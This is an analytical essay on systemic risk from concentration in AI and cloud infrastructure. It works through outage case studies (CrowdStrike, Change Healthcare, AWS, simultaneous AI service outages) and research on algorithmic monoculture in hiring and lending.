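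Firms in the survey described many of their cloud suppliers as highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them. The survey covers a closely regulated industry, and employers who screen job applicants may let software decide more on its own. The Bank of England has told Parliament that its AI Consortium, a group of public and private organisations, is working on the risks of relying on a few model providers.

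### Whether the concentration will last

The leaders change more often in foundation models than in any other layer. The OECD brief counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026, while the number of models in use rose from 22 to 453. It also finds that the number of developers with a model among those offering the best performance for their price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model typically stayed in this group for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026. These findings suggest that no single company has yet secured lasting control of the market.

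Open-weight models add to the competition. Their developers publish the "weights", the numbers that a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable machines can run a copy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into an index of models' abilities, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best models overall. A model three months behind may be an adequate fallback for a bank that reads payslips with AI. A copy on the bank's own machines would also keep working if the developer closed down. But the bank would need the machines and staff to run it, and if thousands of firms adapt the same open model, a flaw in it may reach all of them.

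Some firms already use several models. In *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025*, a survey of 100 technology executives by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, 37 per cent said they used five or more models, up from 29 per cent a year earlier. The sample is small, and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies. A firm with several models may use each for a different job, such as writing code or answering customers, without having prepared any of them to replace another. Even a prepared substitute may make some of the same mistakes as the model it replaces.

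The top three model providers gained share in the British survey even though the number of developers multiplied. This can be consistent with the OECD's findings, because the OECD counted the models on offer, while British firms reported the ones they had chosen. A buyer with 47 developers to choose from may still prefer a familiar name. The top three may also have changed between 2024 and 2026. On this evidence, no developer's lead looks safe, but a few developers may still supply most of the models that firms use at any given time.

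### Many models on few clouds and chips

A bank might keep Anthropic's Claude as a fallback for another company's model and later discover that both run on AWS. Such overlaps are likely because cloud companies invest in model developers, who agree to use their data centres in return. Amazon, for example, invested another $4 billion in Anthropic in November 2024, and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner.

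New cloud companies have appeared, but they too need chips. CoreWeave, for example, rents out computing for AI and competes with Amazon and Microsoft. The OECD report describes Nvidia as both an investor in CoreWeave and a customer, committed until 2032 to buying any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell. More companies like CoreWeave would make the cloud layer less concentrated, but they would not reduce anyone's reliance on Nvidia.

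Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have begun to design their own AI chips, partly to rely less on Nvidia. But designing a chip is much easier than manufacturing it. TSMC's management said in 2024 that 99 per cent of the world's AI accelerators were made with its technology, so a customer who switches to another designer's chips will usually still depend on TSMC. Samsung also makes advanced chips, and Intel has reportedly started large-scale production in the United States, though neither could quickly take over TSMC's work.

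A failure at the bottom of this chain would take longer to reach a bank's customers. If a data centre lost power, a bank that ran everything there might stop operating within minutes. If TSMC's factories stopped, the chips already in data centres would go on working, and the bank might notice nothing until its cloud company ran short of chips for replacement or expansion. The loss of ASML would probably take even longer to matter, because chip factories would keep the machines they had, at least while they could service them. Companies would have more time to prepare for a failure at TSMC or ASML than for a power cut, but they might then have to wait years for a new factory.

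## When one failure stops many organisations at once

Suppose ten hospitals replace their separate computer systems with one shared system. Each hospital may lose less time to breakdowns than before, but all ten now lose it together. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for the hospitals to lose their systems all at once than one at a time.

### The arithmetic of failing together

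Suppose each of ten hospitals has its own system, which is down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At any moment, an average of 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 hospitals are down. If they instead share one system that is down only 0.1 per cent of the time, the average falls to 10 × 0.001 = 0.01. Each hospital's downtime falls tenfold, from about 88 hours a year to about 9.

But with separate systems, three or more hospitals are down at once for only about an hour a year, and all ten almost never are. With the shared system, all ten are down at once for about nine hours a year.

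Let N be the number of hospitals down at a given moment. The average harm then depends on how fast harm grows with N:

| Harm grows with | Separate systems | Shared system |
|---|---|---|
| N | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| N² | 0.109 | 0.100 |
| N³ | 0.128 | 1.0 |

With the shared system, N, the number of hospitals down at once, is 10 for 0.1 per cent of the time and zero otherwise. The average of N² is therefore 0.001 × 10² = 0.1, and the average of N³ is 0.001 × 10³ = 1. For n separate systems, each down a fraction p of the time, the average of N² is np(1 − p) + (np)². With n = 10 and p = 0.01, this is 0.099 + 0.01 = 0.109, only slightly more than the average of N, which is 0.1. The two averages are close because when any hospital is down, it is usually the only one, and 1² = 1.

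If harm is proportional to the number of hospitals down, sharing is ten times better. If harm grows with the square of that number, the two arrangements are nearly equal, and if it grows with the cube, sharing is about eight times worse.

Nobody has measured how quickly harm grows with the number of organisations that fail at once, and the rate surely differs from one service to another. When one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but they can't if every hospital in the city is down, so harm grows faster than the number of failures. For online games, harm probably grows in proportion, since ten games that fail on one evening annoy about as many players as ten that fail on different evenings. Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of failures. A shop whose card machine breaks may lose customers to the shop next door, but if every card machine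 in town breaks, many of those customers will come back the next day.

Most real arrangements are neither fully independent nor fully shared. Engineers often describe them with the beta-factor model, which the American nuclear engineer Karl Fleming developed in the 1970s for the safety systems of reactors. Take a main system and a backup, each of which fails with probability p. A fraction β of each one's failures come from a common cause that disables both. The probability that both are down is then approximately:

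P(both down) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The term βp is the chance that a common cause takes down both systems, and the squared term is the chance that they happen to fail separately at the same time. If each system is down with probability p = 0.01 and a tenth of failures have a common cause (β = 0.1), the chance that both are down is 0.001 + 0.009² = 0.001081. For two fully independent systems, it would be 0.01² = 0.0001, so the common cause makes losing both almost eleven times as likely.

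Adding a third system with the same shared weakness barely helps. It replaces the squared term with a cube, and the total falls only from 0.00108 to 0.00100. To do much better, the owner has to reduce β, for example by putting the backup on another company's cloud. But β is hard to estimate. Reactor engineers use long records of failed pumps and valves, while a bank that uses one AI company as backup for another has very little evidence to work from.

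### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, sells a program called the Falcon sensor that monitors computers for signs of attack. On Windows it runs in the innermost part of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine.

In February 2024 CrowdStrike gave its Falcon sensor a new way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. The definition of this feature listed 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. For months this did no harm, because CrowdStrike's detection rules accepted any value for the 21st input and the sensor never checked it. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out two more rules. Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages* explains that one of them required the sensor to check the 21st input. According to CrowdStrike's *Executive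 Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024), the sensor then read memory beyond the end of its list of inputs, and Windows crashed.

Many machines crashed every time they restarted because they loaded the same file again. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* puts the number of affected machines at more than 8 million, and Microsoft estimated 8.5 million. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but they belonged disproportionately to large organisations that could afford this kind of security software.

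CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already reached customers worldwide because the company did not release this type of update in stages. Some customers had chosen to run an older version of the sensor so that others would encounter new faults first, but that choice did not cover detection rules. This was a pure common-cause failure, in which the machines crashed because they had all received the same file, not because one had infected or overloaded another.

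Airlines grounded flights, some American emergency call centres lost service, and many British family doctors could not open patients' records. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals they examined. Delta, an American airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than its main rivals.

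Withdrawing the file did not help computers that crashed before they could connect to the internet. In many cases, somebody had to start the computer in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, and often had to find the key to an encrypted disk first. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of sensors were online by 24 July and about 99 per cent by 29 July. The number online normally varies by about 1 per cent from week to week, so recovery was essentially complete after ten days.

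Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures, estimated that the outage directly cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it comes from a model of which firms used the software and how much an hour's interruption costs them.

### The attack on Change Healthcare

Repairs took much longer at Change Healthcare, which UnitedHealth bought in 2022. Change carries insurance claims and payments between American insurers and the pharmacies, doctors and hospitals they pay. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year.

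Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, told Congress in May 2024 how the attack happened. On 12 February, criminals used stolen login details to enter a portal that let staff work remotely. The portal did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The intruders moved through Change's network and copied data for nine days, then encrypted its systems on 21 February and demanded a ransom. UnitedHealth paid them $22 million in bitcoin.

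UnitedHealth also disconnected Change from its customers to stop the attackers from reaching them. This seems to have protected the customers' computers, but it immediately cut off their service. Pharmacies could not check what a patient's insurance would pay, and hospitals whose own systems still worked could not send their bills. Witty told senators that the attack had locked Change's older backup systems as well. In the beta-factor model, β was high because an intruder who reached the main systems could also reach the backups.

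In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals in March 2024, 94 per cent reported financial harm and 74 per cent reported direct effects on patient care, such as delays in getting insurers to authorise treatment. The association was asking for government help at the time, and hospitals in difficulty had more reason to answer, so the true shares may have been lower. The attackers also obtained personal data on about 190 million people, more than half the American population.

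Electronic prescribing and most pharmacy claims returned in about two weeks. Change Healthcare began to reconnect customers for medical claims about four weeks after the attack, but did not fully restore its main claims service until November. UnitedHealth lent about $9 billion to doctors and hospitals that had run short of cash. It put its own losses for 2024 at about $3.1 billion, which does not include what those doctors and hospitals lost.

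The loans suggest that the length of each failure also matters, and the hospital arithmetic leaves it out. A clinic with a month's savings can pay its nurses through ten separate one-week interruptions if it catches up on its billing after each one. A single ten-week interruption might close it, although the total downtime is the same.

### The Amazon Web Services failure

Many companies run their software in AWS's northern Virginia data centres, one of the largest groups in its cloud. A failure there on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in DynamoDB, a database service that AWS's customers use and many of AWS's own services depend on.

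A program finds DynamoDB by looking up its network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address book. AWS updates DynamoDB's entry automatically. According to AWS's account, it ran three copies of the updating software in separate locations, so that one could fail without harm. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. While it was working on an old list of addresses, another copy installed a newer list and began deleting out-of-date ones. The slow copy then overwrote the new list with the old one, and the clean-up deleted the old list. This left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the software could not repair it.

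The three copies were there for safety, but the fault was in how they interacted, so adding another could not have fixed it. From 11.48 p.m. Pacific time, programs could not find DynamoDB in Virginia. Engineers restored the entry by hand at 2.25 a.m.

By then the failure had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2 uses DynamoDB to keep track of the physical machines those servers run on, and many of its records had expired during the failure. When DynamoDB came back, EC2's control software tried to renew so many records at once that requests timed out and rejoined the queue, making it even longer. Engineers had to limit new requests and restart parts of the system. Further delays in setting up network connections then disrupted the equipment that spreads traffic among servers. The last of these main problems ended shortly after 2 p.m., more than fourteen hours after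 the disruption began, although the database fault itself had lasted less than three hours.

Snapchat, the messaging app Signal, the payment app Venmo, several British banks and the British tax authority's website had trouble. Some customers outside Virginia were affected because certain AWS functions used worldwide depend on systems there. Users sent more than 17 million reports to Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about online services. CyberCube, which models cyber risks for insurers, estimated insured losses at $38 million to $581 million. Parametrix put the direct loss to American companies at $500 million to $650 million, about a tenth of its figure for the CrowdStrike outage. The loss was probably smaller partly because AWS could repair its systems centrally, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had to fix many of their machines in person, one by one.

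### The outages of 3 September 2026

Less than a year later, three competing AI services failed on the same Thursday morning in the United States. They were Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok.

| Service | Trouble began (UTC) | Trouble ended (UTC) | Cause given by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
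| ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | 14:43 | 16:55 | A routing error |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the stated causes. OpenAI applied a fix for the routing error after about half an hour, but recorded another period of errors before declaring the incident over. The failures were partial. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) collects status updates showing that Anthropic first listed several versions of Claude as affected, and that by 15:25 only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still had problems. The errors at OpenAI affected fifteen parts of ChatGPT, including login, search and voice.

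Some people lost a service even though they had not knowingly signed up with any of these companies. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor, a tool for writing software, blamed its problems that morning on Grok and Claude. The 340,000 figure counts complaints about ChatGPT worldwide, and doesn't show how many people lost access or what harm this caused them. The status notices from Anthropic and OpenAI list products and models, but don't include the number of people affected or an estimate of losses.

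Many people suspected that the outages had a common cause. For Grok and Claude, the obvious candidate is Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic had agreed to rent all its capacity. After the outage SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners", but Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) notes that it did not name them, and that Anthropic had not said whether its problem was related. Anthropic also uses several other companies' data centres. Its recorded trouble started seven minutes before Grok's, but this proves little because a company may take a few minutes to notice a fault. The link is plausible but unconfirmed, and as Realtid's *Alla tre stora chattbotar låg nere samtidigt* points out, it would not explain ChatGPT's outage.

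Some reports blamed the outages on Microsoft's cloud, Azure, particularly its data centres in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* checked Azure's official history the next day and found no such incident. AWS and Google Cloud reported no downtime either, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, told ITPro that its services were working normally. A large public cloud failure is therefore unlikely, but a smaller shared component that appears on no status page could still have failed.

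**Overload.** Other users guessed that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. If so, this was a cascading failure, like the crash of the second bank's website in the lending example. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began 80 minutes after Claude's. But OpenAI blamed a routing error, which can overload servers without any extra visitors. On 14 July 2026, for example, OpenAI accidentally sent too much of its web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and many people could not load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. Extra visitors could have made a similar error worse in September, but showing that they did would require OpenAI's traffic figures for that morning.

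On 3 September the ChatGPT and Claude incidents overlapped for 93 minutes. Notebookcheck reports the companies' own figures for the previous 90 days, when ChatGPT was available 99.64 per cent of the time and Claude's website 99.4 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would be down at once for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or about 11 minutes a year, so it would take about eight years to accumulate 93 minutes of overlap by coincidence.

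A coincidence is still quite believable, at least between ChatGPT and the other two. The calculation assumes that failures are equally likely at any hour, but engineers probably change more things on a weekday morning, when use of the services is also rising. Two companies with no shared equipment could therefore still tend to fail at the same times of day. The percentages also average over many models and kinds of user, so they may not show that a morning was very bad for some of them. An overlap between any of the six possible pairs of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Google's Gemini would have made the news, which increases the chance of seeing one by coincidence. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* likewise concludes that the evidence supports overlapping outages and not one common outage.

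CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* observes that the cause of the outages made little difference that morning to a company that kept ChatGPT as its backup for Claude. The cause matters more for predicting future outages. If two suppliers share a data centre, they will probably fail together again, but a pure coincidence doesn't help predict what will happen the following month.

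OpenAI's accounts of two other failures show both mechanisms. OpenAI (2026) reported that on 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at an outside infrastructure provider disrupted ChatGPT and the connection that business customers use. Service began to recover after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic defences against malicious traffic then caused a second disruption, and full recovery took nearly seven hours in all. In another incident, cloud maintenance made one copy of a database unavailable. According to OpenAI, the remaining copies in that region could not handle the whole load, so requests slowed down or failed, which created more load.

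### Counting the failures of AI services

Ookla, which runs Downdetector, has tried to measure whether such failures are becoming more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports Ookla's analysis of 3.72 million complaints from American users between 1 January 2025 and 16 April 2026. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption for a service if complaints exceeded ten times the service's daily median for the whole period. The combined total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 major disruptions in the first quarter of 2025 to 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

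Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 major disruptions, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. A fast-growing service meets the definition much more easily, so these counts don't show that Claude was about twenty times less reliable than ChatGPT. Claude received almost no complaints for roughly the first 195 of the 471 days, until the middle of July 2025. Its median day must therefore be one of the quieter days after that, at about the fifteenth percentile of those later days if they all drew more complaints than the early ones. If the median day brought 100 complaints, the threshold would be 1,000. If Claude had since gained so many users that an ordinary day brought 400, a day with only two and a half times the usual number of complaints would count as a major disruption.

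ChatGPT, by contrast, has so many users that it draws many complaints even on ordinary days, so a day needs more complaints to count as a major disruption. It had four of the five days with the most complaints about AI services in the data, including 2 December 2025, with about 68,000, but only two major disruptions in the first quarter of 2026. Its median daily complaints were lower in April 2026 than a year earlier, even though people were using its coding tool far more.

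User complaints can also mislead because people may complain when their own connection has failed or they have used up their allowance, and they may blame the wrong company. On 3 September Downdetector collected about 500 complaints about Gemini, but Google never confirmed a general outage. Still, the companies' own records are not clearly better. Notebookcheck found that complaints rose that morning before the official notices appeared. It also found that, one day after an incident had affected four parts of Codex, OpenAI listed Codex as 100 per cent available over the previous 90 days. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) cautions that a company with more recorded incidents may simply be more open about them.

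Ookla's total also does not show how often services failed together, because it counts each service separately and a day on which two failed adds two. Claude had a major disruption on 39 of the quarter's 90 days (43 per cent). If the other services' 12 disruptions had fallen at random, about five would have landed on those days. A common cause would make the number clearly higher than five, but the published totals do not show how many disruptions fell on the same days as Claude's.

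Luke Kehoe, Ookla's lead analyst, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) that AI is becoming "a deeper single point of failure than cloud alone", because a business that uses an AI service is exposed to faults in both the cloud and the AI company's own systems. He is right that the second layer adds risk. If the cloud is available 99.9 per cent of the time and the AI company's software 99.5 per cent, a customer who needs both has service at most 99.5 per cent of the time, and about 99.4 per cent if the two fail independently. But AI is a single point of failure only if customers have nothing else to use, and complaints cannot establish that.

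### Are large providers more reliable than what they replaced?

Defenders of cloud computing reply that small organisations also had outages when they ran their own servers, and that those outages probably lasted longer. A hospital with two technicians may have old machines, untested backups and nobody on duty at night, whereas AWS has specialists on call at all hours. Newspapers report AWS failures because so many people are affected, but few outsiders hear about a broken server at one hospital.

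This reply is strong. A business that was down for the whole of the October 2025 failure, and had no other outages that year, was still available more than 99.8 per cent of the time, far better than the 99 per cent assumed for the hospitals' own systems. However, nobody keeps a central record of failures in hospitals' own systems, so the comparison rests largely on engineers' experience and the plausible idea that specialists run systems better.

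A large provider is not necessarily a careful one. Change Healthcare's owner was one of the biggest companies in the world, yet the attackers got in through a portal that lacked an ordinary precaution. Criminals also attack individual hospitals, but an attack on one hospital does not stop claims across the country. SÅRK raised the same objection to large computing centres in 1979.

The reply is weaker for at least some AI providers. Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, reports in *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) that the Claude connection for business customers was available about 99.05 per cent of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. It calls this substandard for business use. A shared system with that record would barely reduce the ten hospitals' average downtime compared with separate systems. If harm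 grows with the square of the number of hospitals down at once, the shared system would cause nearly nine times as much harm on average.

Uptime improved later in the year. Notebookcheck reports 99.5 per cent for the same Claude service in the 90 days to early September and 99.94 per cent for OpenAI's equivalent. At 99.94 per cent, sharing would cause less harm than the separate systems even if harm grew with the square, but not if it grew with the cube. Both companies measured their own performance, and a system's record can change considerably from one quarter to the next.

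The right baseline for reliability is also less obvious for AI than for cloud computing. A cloud service usually replaces a firm's own server, whereas an AI model may replace clerks who read documents. Each clerk is absent much more than 1 per cent of the time, but they are rarely all absent on the same day. A firm that keeps some of its clerks can return to manual work when the model fails, if they still know how to do it.

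Availability percentages are also a poor guide to rare, long failures. A system that is down for nine hours every year and one that is down for five weeks once a century are both about 99.9 per cent available. A hospital could probably get through nine hours with paper forms, but five weeks would be much harder. No cloud or AI company has existed long enough to show which kind of system it runs, and a 90-day record of either kind would usually contain no long failure.

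## Whether many deciders do worse with one shared algorithm

A shared system can do harm without breaking down. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved in 2021 that when firms all adopt the same algorithm to rank job applicants, they may hire worse people as a group than they did before, even if the algorithm ranks applicants more accurately than any firm's own recruiters can.

### Two firms and a better ranking

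In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Some candidates would be worth more to an employer than others, but the firms have only imperfect rankings of them. Each firm can have its own recruiters rank the candidates or use an outside algorithm that is more accurate on average. The two firms' recruiters make mistakes independently, while firms that both use the algorithm get the same ranking, with the same mistakes. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest person on its list who is still available.

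Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm more accurate than two firms' recruiters, however accurate the recruiters are, that each firm does better by using, whatever the other firm does. But if both firms use it, their two hires are worth less in total than if both had relied on their recruiters.

A small example shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is a star, the other two are equally ordinary, and each firm cares only about getting the star. Recruiters rank her first 50 per cent of the time, second 30 per cent and third 20 per cent. The algorithm ranks her first 60 per cent of the time, second 20 per cent and third 20 per cent. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

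| | Rival uses its recruiters | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 41.25% | 38% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 47.5% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms adopt it. Each then has a 40 per cent chance of hiring the star, compared with 41.25 per cent if neither had adopted it. The chance that one of them hires her falls from 82.5 to 80 per cent.

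The loss comes from the cases in which the first firm misses the star. The second firm must then choose between her and one ordinary candidate. Its own recruiters would pick her 65 per cent of the time. If it uses the same list that has just misled the first firm, it picks her only 50 per cent of the time, so it might as well toss a coin. The algorithm makes the first firm's mistake rarer (40 per cent instead of 50), but it also makes the second firm worse at correcting it:

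- Both use recruiters: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.825
- Both use the algorithm: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The two firms together would have the best chance of hiring the star, 85.5 per cent, if only one of them used the algorithm. But the firm that kept its recruiters would have only a 38 per cent chance and would gain by switching to the algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox in road traffic, where a new road can make everyone's journey longer because each driver gains by taking it.

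One of the theorem's two conditions is that a firm hiring second does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, since the rival then leaves better people behind. The other is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings put different people first, the person at the top of either list is better, on average, than the person second on that list.

Some standard models of ranking do not meet this second requirement, though it sounds obvious. In the Plackett–Luce model, for example, a random draw that favours better candidates fills first place, and another draw of the same kind fills second place from those who remain. The second name on the list is then as good as the one an independent ranking would pick from the remaining candidates, so firms lose nothing by sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found a case, with fifteen candidates, in which the firm hiring second would do better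 to copy its rival's ranking than to use an independent one of equal accuracy.

The losses they calculated in their examples are mostly small. With three candidates and errors that follow a bell curve, sharing could reduce the value of the two firms' hires by about 4 per cent. With three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. An accurate enough algorithm removes the loss. If the algorithm in the star example ranked her first 65 per cent of the time and second 20 per cent, sharing it would raise the pair's chance of hiring her to 85 per cent. The theorem therefore shows that an algorithm can be better for each firm without being better for all of them together, but it gives little reason to expect a disaster.

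### Many firms, many chances

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with many firms, where sharing an algorithm means losing more independent opinions than it does with two firms. Each applicant has a true value, and each firm sees that value plus a random error. The error is the same for all firms if they share an algorithm and independent for each firm if they use separate ones. There are more applicants than jobs, and applicants differ at random in which firms they prefer.

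Peng and Garg assume that the market reaches a *stable matching*, in which no firm and applicant would both rather have each other than what they have. In this model, that means every firm has the same pass mark and makes an offer to everyone who scores above it. Applicants then take the offer they like best, and the pass mark settles where it just fills the jobs. An applicant with true value v gets a job if:

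- Shared algorithm: v + X > P
- Separate algorithms: v + max(X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ) > P′

Here X is the shared error, X₁ to Xₘ are the errors of the m separate firms, and P and P′ are the pass marks. An applicant needs only one offer, so only her best score counts when the algorithms are separate. P′ is higher than P because separate algorithms give everyone more chances to pass.

Choosing people by their highest score is a good way to find the best ones if each person has enough scores. Suppose Ann's true value is 0.6 and Ben's is 0.5, and that each score can be off by up to 0.5 in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely. If one firm scores them both, Ben beats Ann about 40 per cent of the time. If ten firms score them separately, Ben's best score beats Ann's best about 16 per cent of the time, and with thirty firms this falls to about 2 per cent. By then each of them has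 probably had at least one score close to the maximum possible, which is 1.1 for Ann and 1.0 for Ben. They have been about equally lucky, so Ann's higher true value almost always puts her ahead.

Peng and Garg prove that, as the number of firms using separate algorithms grows, the jobs go almost entirely to the best applicants. When firms share one algorithm, adding more firms makes no difference, and some strong applicants still go without a job. Many firms using separate algorithms can therefore choose better applicants overall than if they all shared a more accurate one.

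The proof requires very large errors to be rare, as they are when errors follow a bell curve. If they are common, an applicant's best score mostly shows whether some algorithm greatly overrated them. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that separate algorithms then do no better, in the limit, than choosing at random.

The benefit also depends on people applying widely. In an extension of the model, Peng and Garg found that extra applications improve an applicant's chances under separate algorithms but not under a shared one. In American college admissions, an application can cost up to $100, and students who sent fifteen or more through one widely used form were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school. If some applicants can afford many more applications than others, their best scores partly reflect their wealth.

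A shared algorithm also benefits successful applicants. An applicant who passes at one firm passes at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets it at their favourite firm. With separate algorithms, people more often have to settle for a firm lower on their list.

### Being shut out of a whole field

A firm that hires the wrong person loses some money, but the person it should have hired may lose much more. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, ask when an arbitrary rejection wrongs someone. They call a rule arbitrary, roughly, if it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly on the available evidence. An example is a rule to interview only people who wear purple shoelaces.

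They argue that a single employer who uses such a rule generally does applicants no wrong. The employer is foolish, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. They make exceptions, for instance where an employer has promised to use other criteria, and they treat racial discrimination as wrong for reasons unrelated to arbitrariness.

Creel and Hellman reach a different conclusion if the same rule governs a whole field. Suppose the data used to train a hiring algorithm contains only a few graduates of Williams College, all of whom happened to be terrible employees. The algorithm may then reject Williams graduates in general. A capable graduate rejected by one employer can apply elsewhere, but if most employers use the algorithm, she may find no work in her field. Creel and Hellman argue that excluding someone from so many opportunities is a harm that needs a justification,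 and that an accident in the training data does not provide one. Accuracy would count in a rule's favour, though they think exclusion on that scale is troubling even when the rule is accurate.

The usual tests for fairness might not detect the problem, because an algorithm could select equal proportions of men and women and still misjudge the same individuals every time. Creel and Hellman would make it illegal for one company's algorithms to dominate an entire sector of hiring or lending, but they doubt that this would be enough. Competing companies that train on the same data may all pick up the same accidental pattern.

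Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, develop the argument with the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a *bottleneck*, a narrow place that people must pass through to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it bars people outright instead of just counting against them. They mainly illustrate this with an imaginary society where warriors have all the wealth and respect, and a contest at sixteen decides who becomes one. Even if the contest were perfectly accurate and every child had the same training, someone with a gift for music would have no way to a good life. Jain and colleagues conclude that a severe bottleneck sometimes needs loosening even when it selects people correctly.

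They think having many algorithms, criteria or organisations making decisions is useful only if it gives people of different kinds several chances at things they value. One algorithm could in principle be enough. They imagine a rich society in which a single algorithm gives 99 per cent of people a good life and excludes a different 1 per cent each year. Ten algorithms from ten companies would be worse if they all favoured the same small group. On this view, the number of algorithms matters much less than how many people they exclude and whether they keep excluding the same ones.

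### If the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan deny that sharing an algorithm leaves more people without jobs. If 150 people want 100 jobs and firms fill every job, 50 people will go without, no matter how the firms choose. Even when firms share a ranking, someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up ranks highest among those still available.

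The paper's example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Firm 1 hires first, and every ranking is equally likely.

With one shared ranking, there are six possible orders. C goes without a job only if she comes last, which happens in two of them (A-B-C and B-A-C).

If the two firms rank candidates separately, each has six possible rankings, which makes 36 pairs. C is not hired if Firm 1 hires A or B and Firm 2 prefers the other one to C. Firm 1 puts A or B first in four of its six rankings. For each of those four, three of Firm 2's six rankings place the remaining rival above C, so C is not hired in 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs.

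C's chance of going without is one-third either way, because one of the three must miss out and random rankings favour nobody. The example counters the claim that sharing shuts out more people, but it cannot show whether sharing shuts out the wrong ones. In the star example, one person in three also goes without under either arrangement, but the star misses out 20 per cent of the time if both firms use the algorithm and 17.5 per cent if both use their recruiters.

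Critics also worry that the excluded people will belong to the same race or sex, since a single biased algorithm would be enough to shut out a group if every firm shared it. Hedden and Raghavan point out that ninety firms with separate algorithms could also shut out a group, even if not all ninety algorithms were biased against it. A person can come second on all ninety lists and still get no job, if each firm has one vacancy and a different favourite. They conclude that the risk to a group depends on the available algorithms. If each of them put some group at the very bottom, sharing one would be more dangerous, but if none did, only separate algorithms could shut out a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings.

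Sharing one algorithm might also leave the same people unemployed year after year. Hedden and Raghavan reply that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so its rankings change. They add that separate algorithms may also keep choosing the same people if they are better at finding the best ones. This is probably their least reassuring answer, because it relies on vendors updating their information promptly.

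They assume a fixed number of jobs, which is reasonable for most hiring, though not exact. They concede that firms with the same ranking might all pursue the same few candidates, leaving some posts empty.

### When a refusal frees no place for anyone else

The reply is much weaker if a decision-maker approves everyone who scores above a fixed mark. Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared algorithm would then exclude more people in hiring, but they object that the comparison assumes there would be more jobs under separate algorithms. That is a good objection for jobs, but the number of loans or benefit awards can vary with the decisions.

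Suppose ten lenders each refuse 10 per cent of sound borrowers by mistake. If they share an algorithm, 100 of every 1,000 sound borrowers get no loan anywhere. If their mistakes are independent, almost every sound borrower who applies to all ten gets a loan. But independence also helps unsound borrowers. If each lender wrongly approves 10 per cent of them, 100 in 1,000 can get a loan when the algorithm is shared, and about 650 in 1,000 can when the mistakes are independent. Real lenders' mistakes overlap, so the true figures would lie in between. Lenders with separate algorithms would still exclude fewer sound borrowers and make more bad loans.

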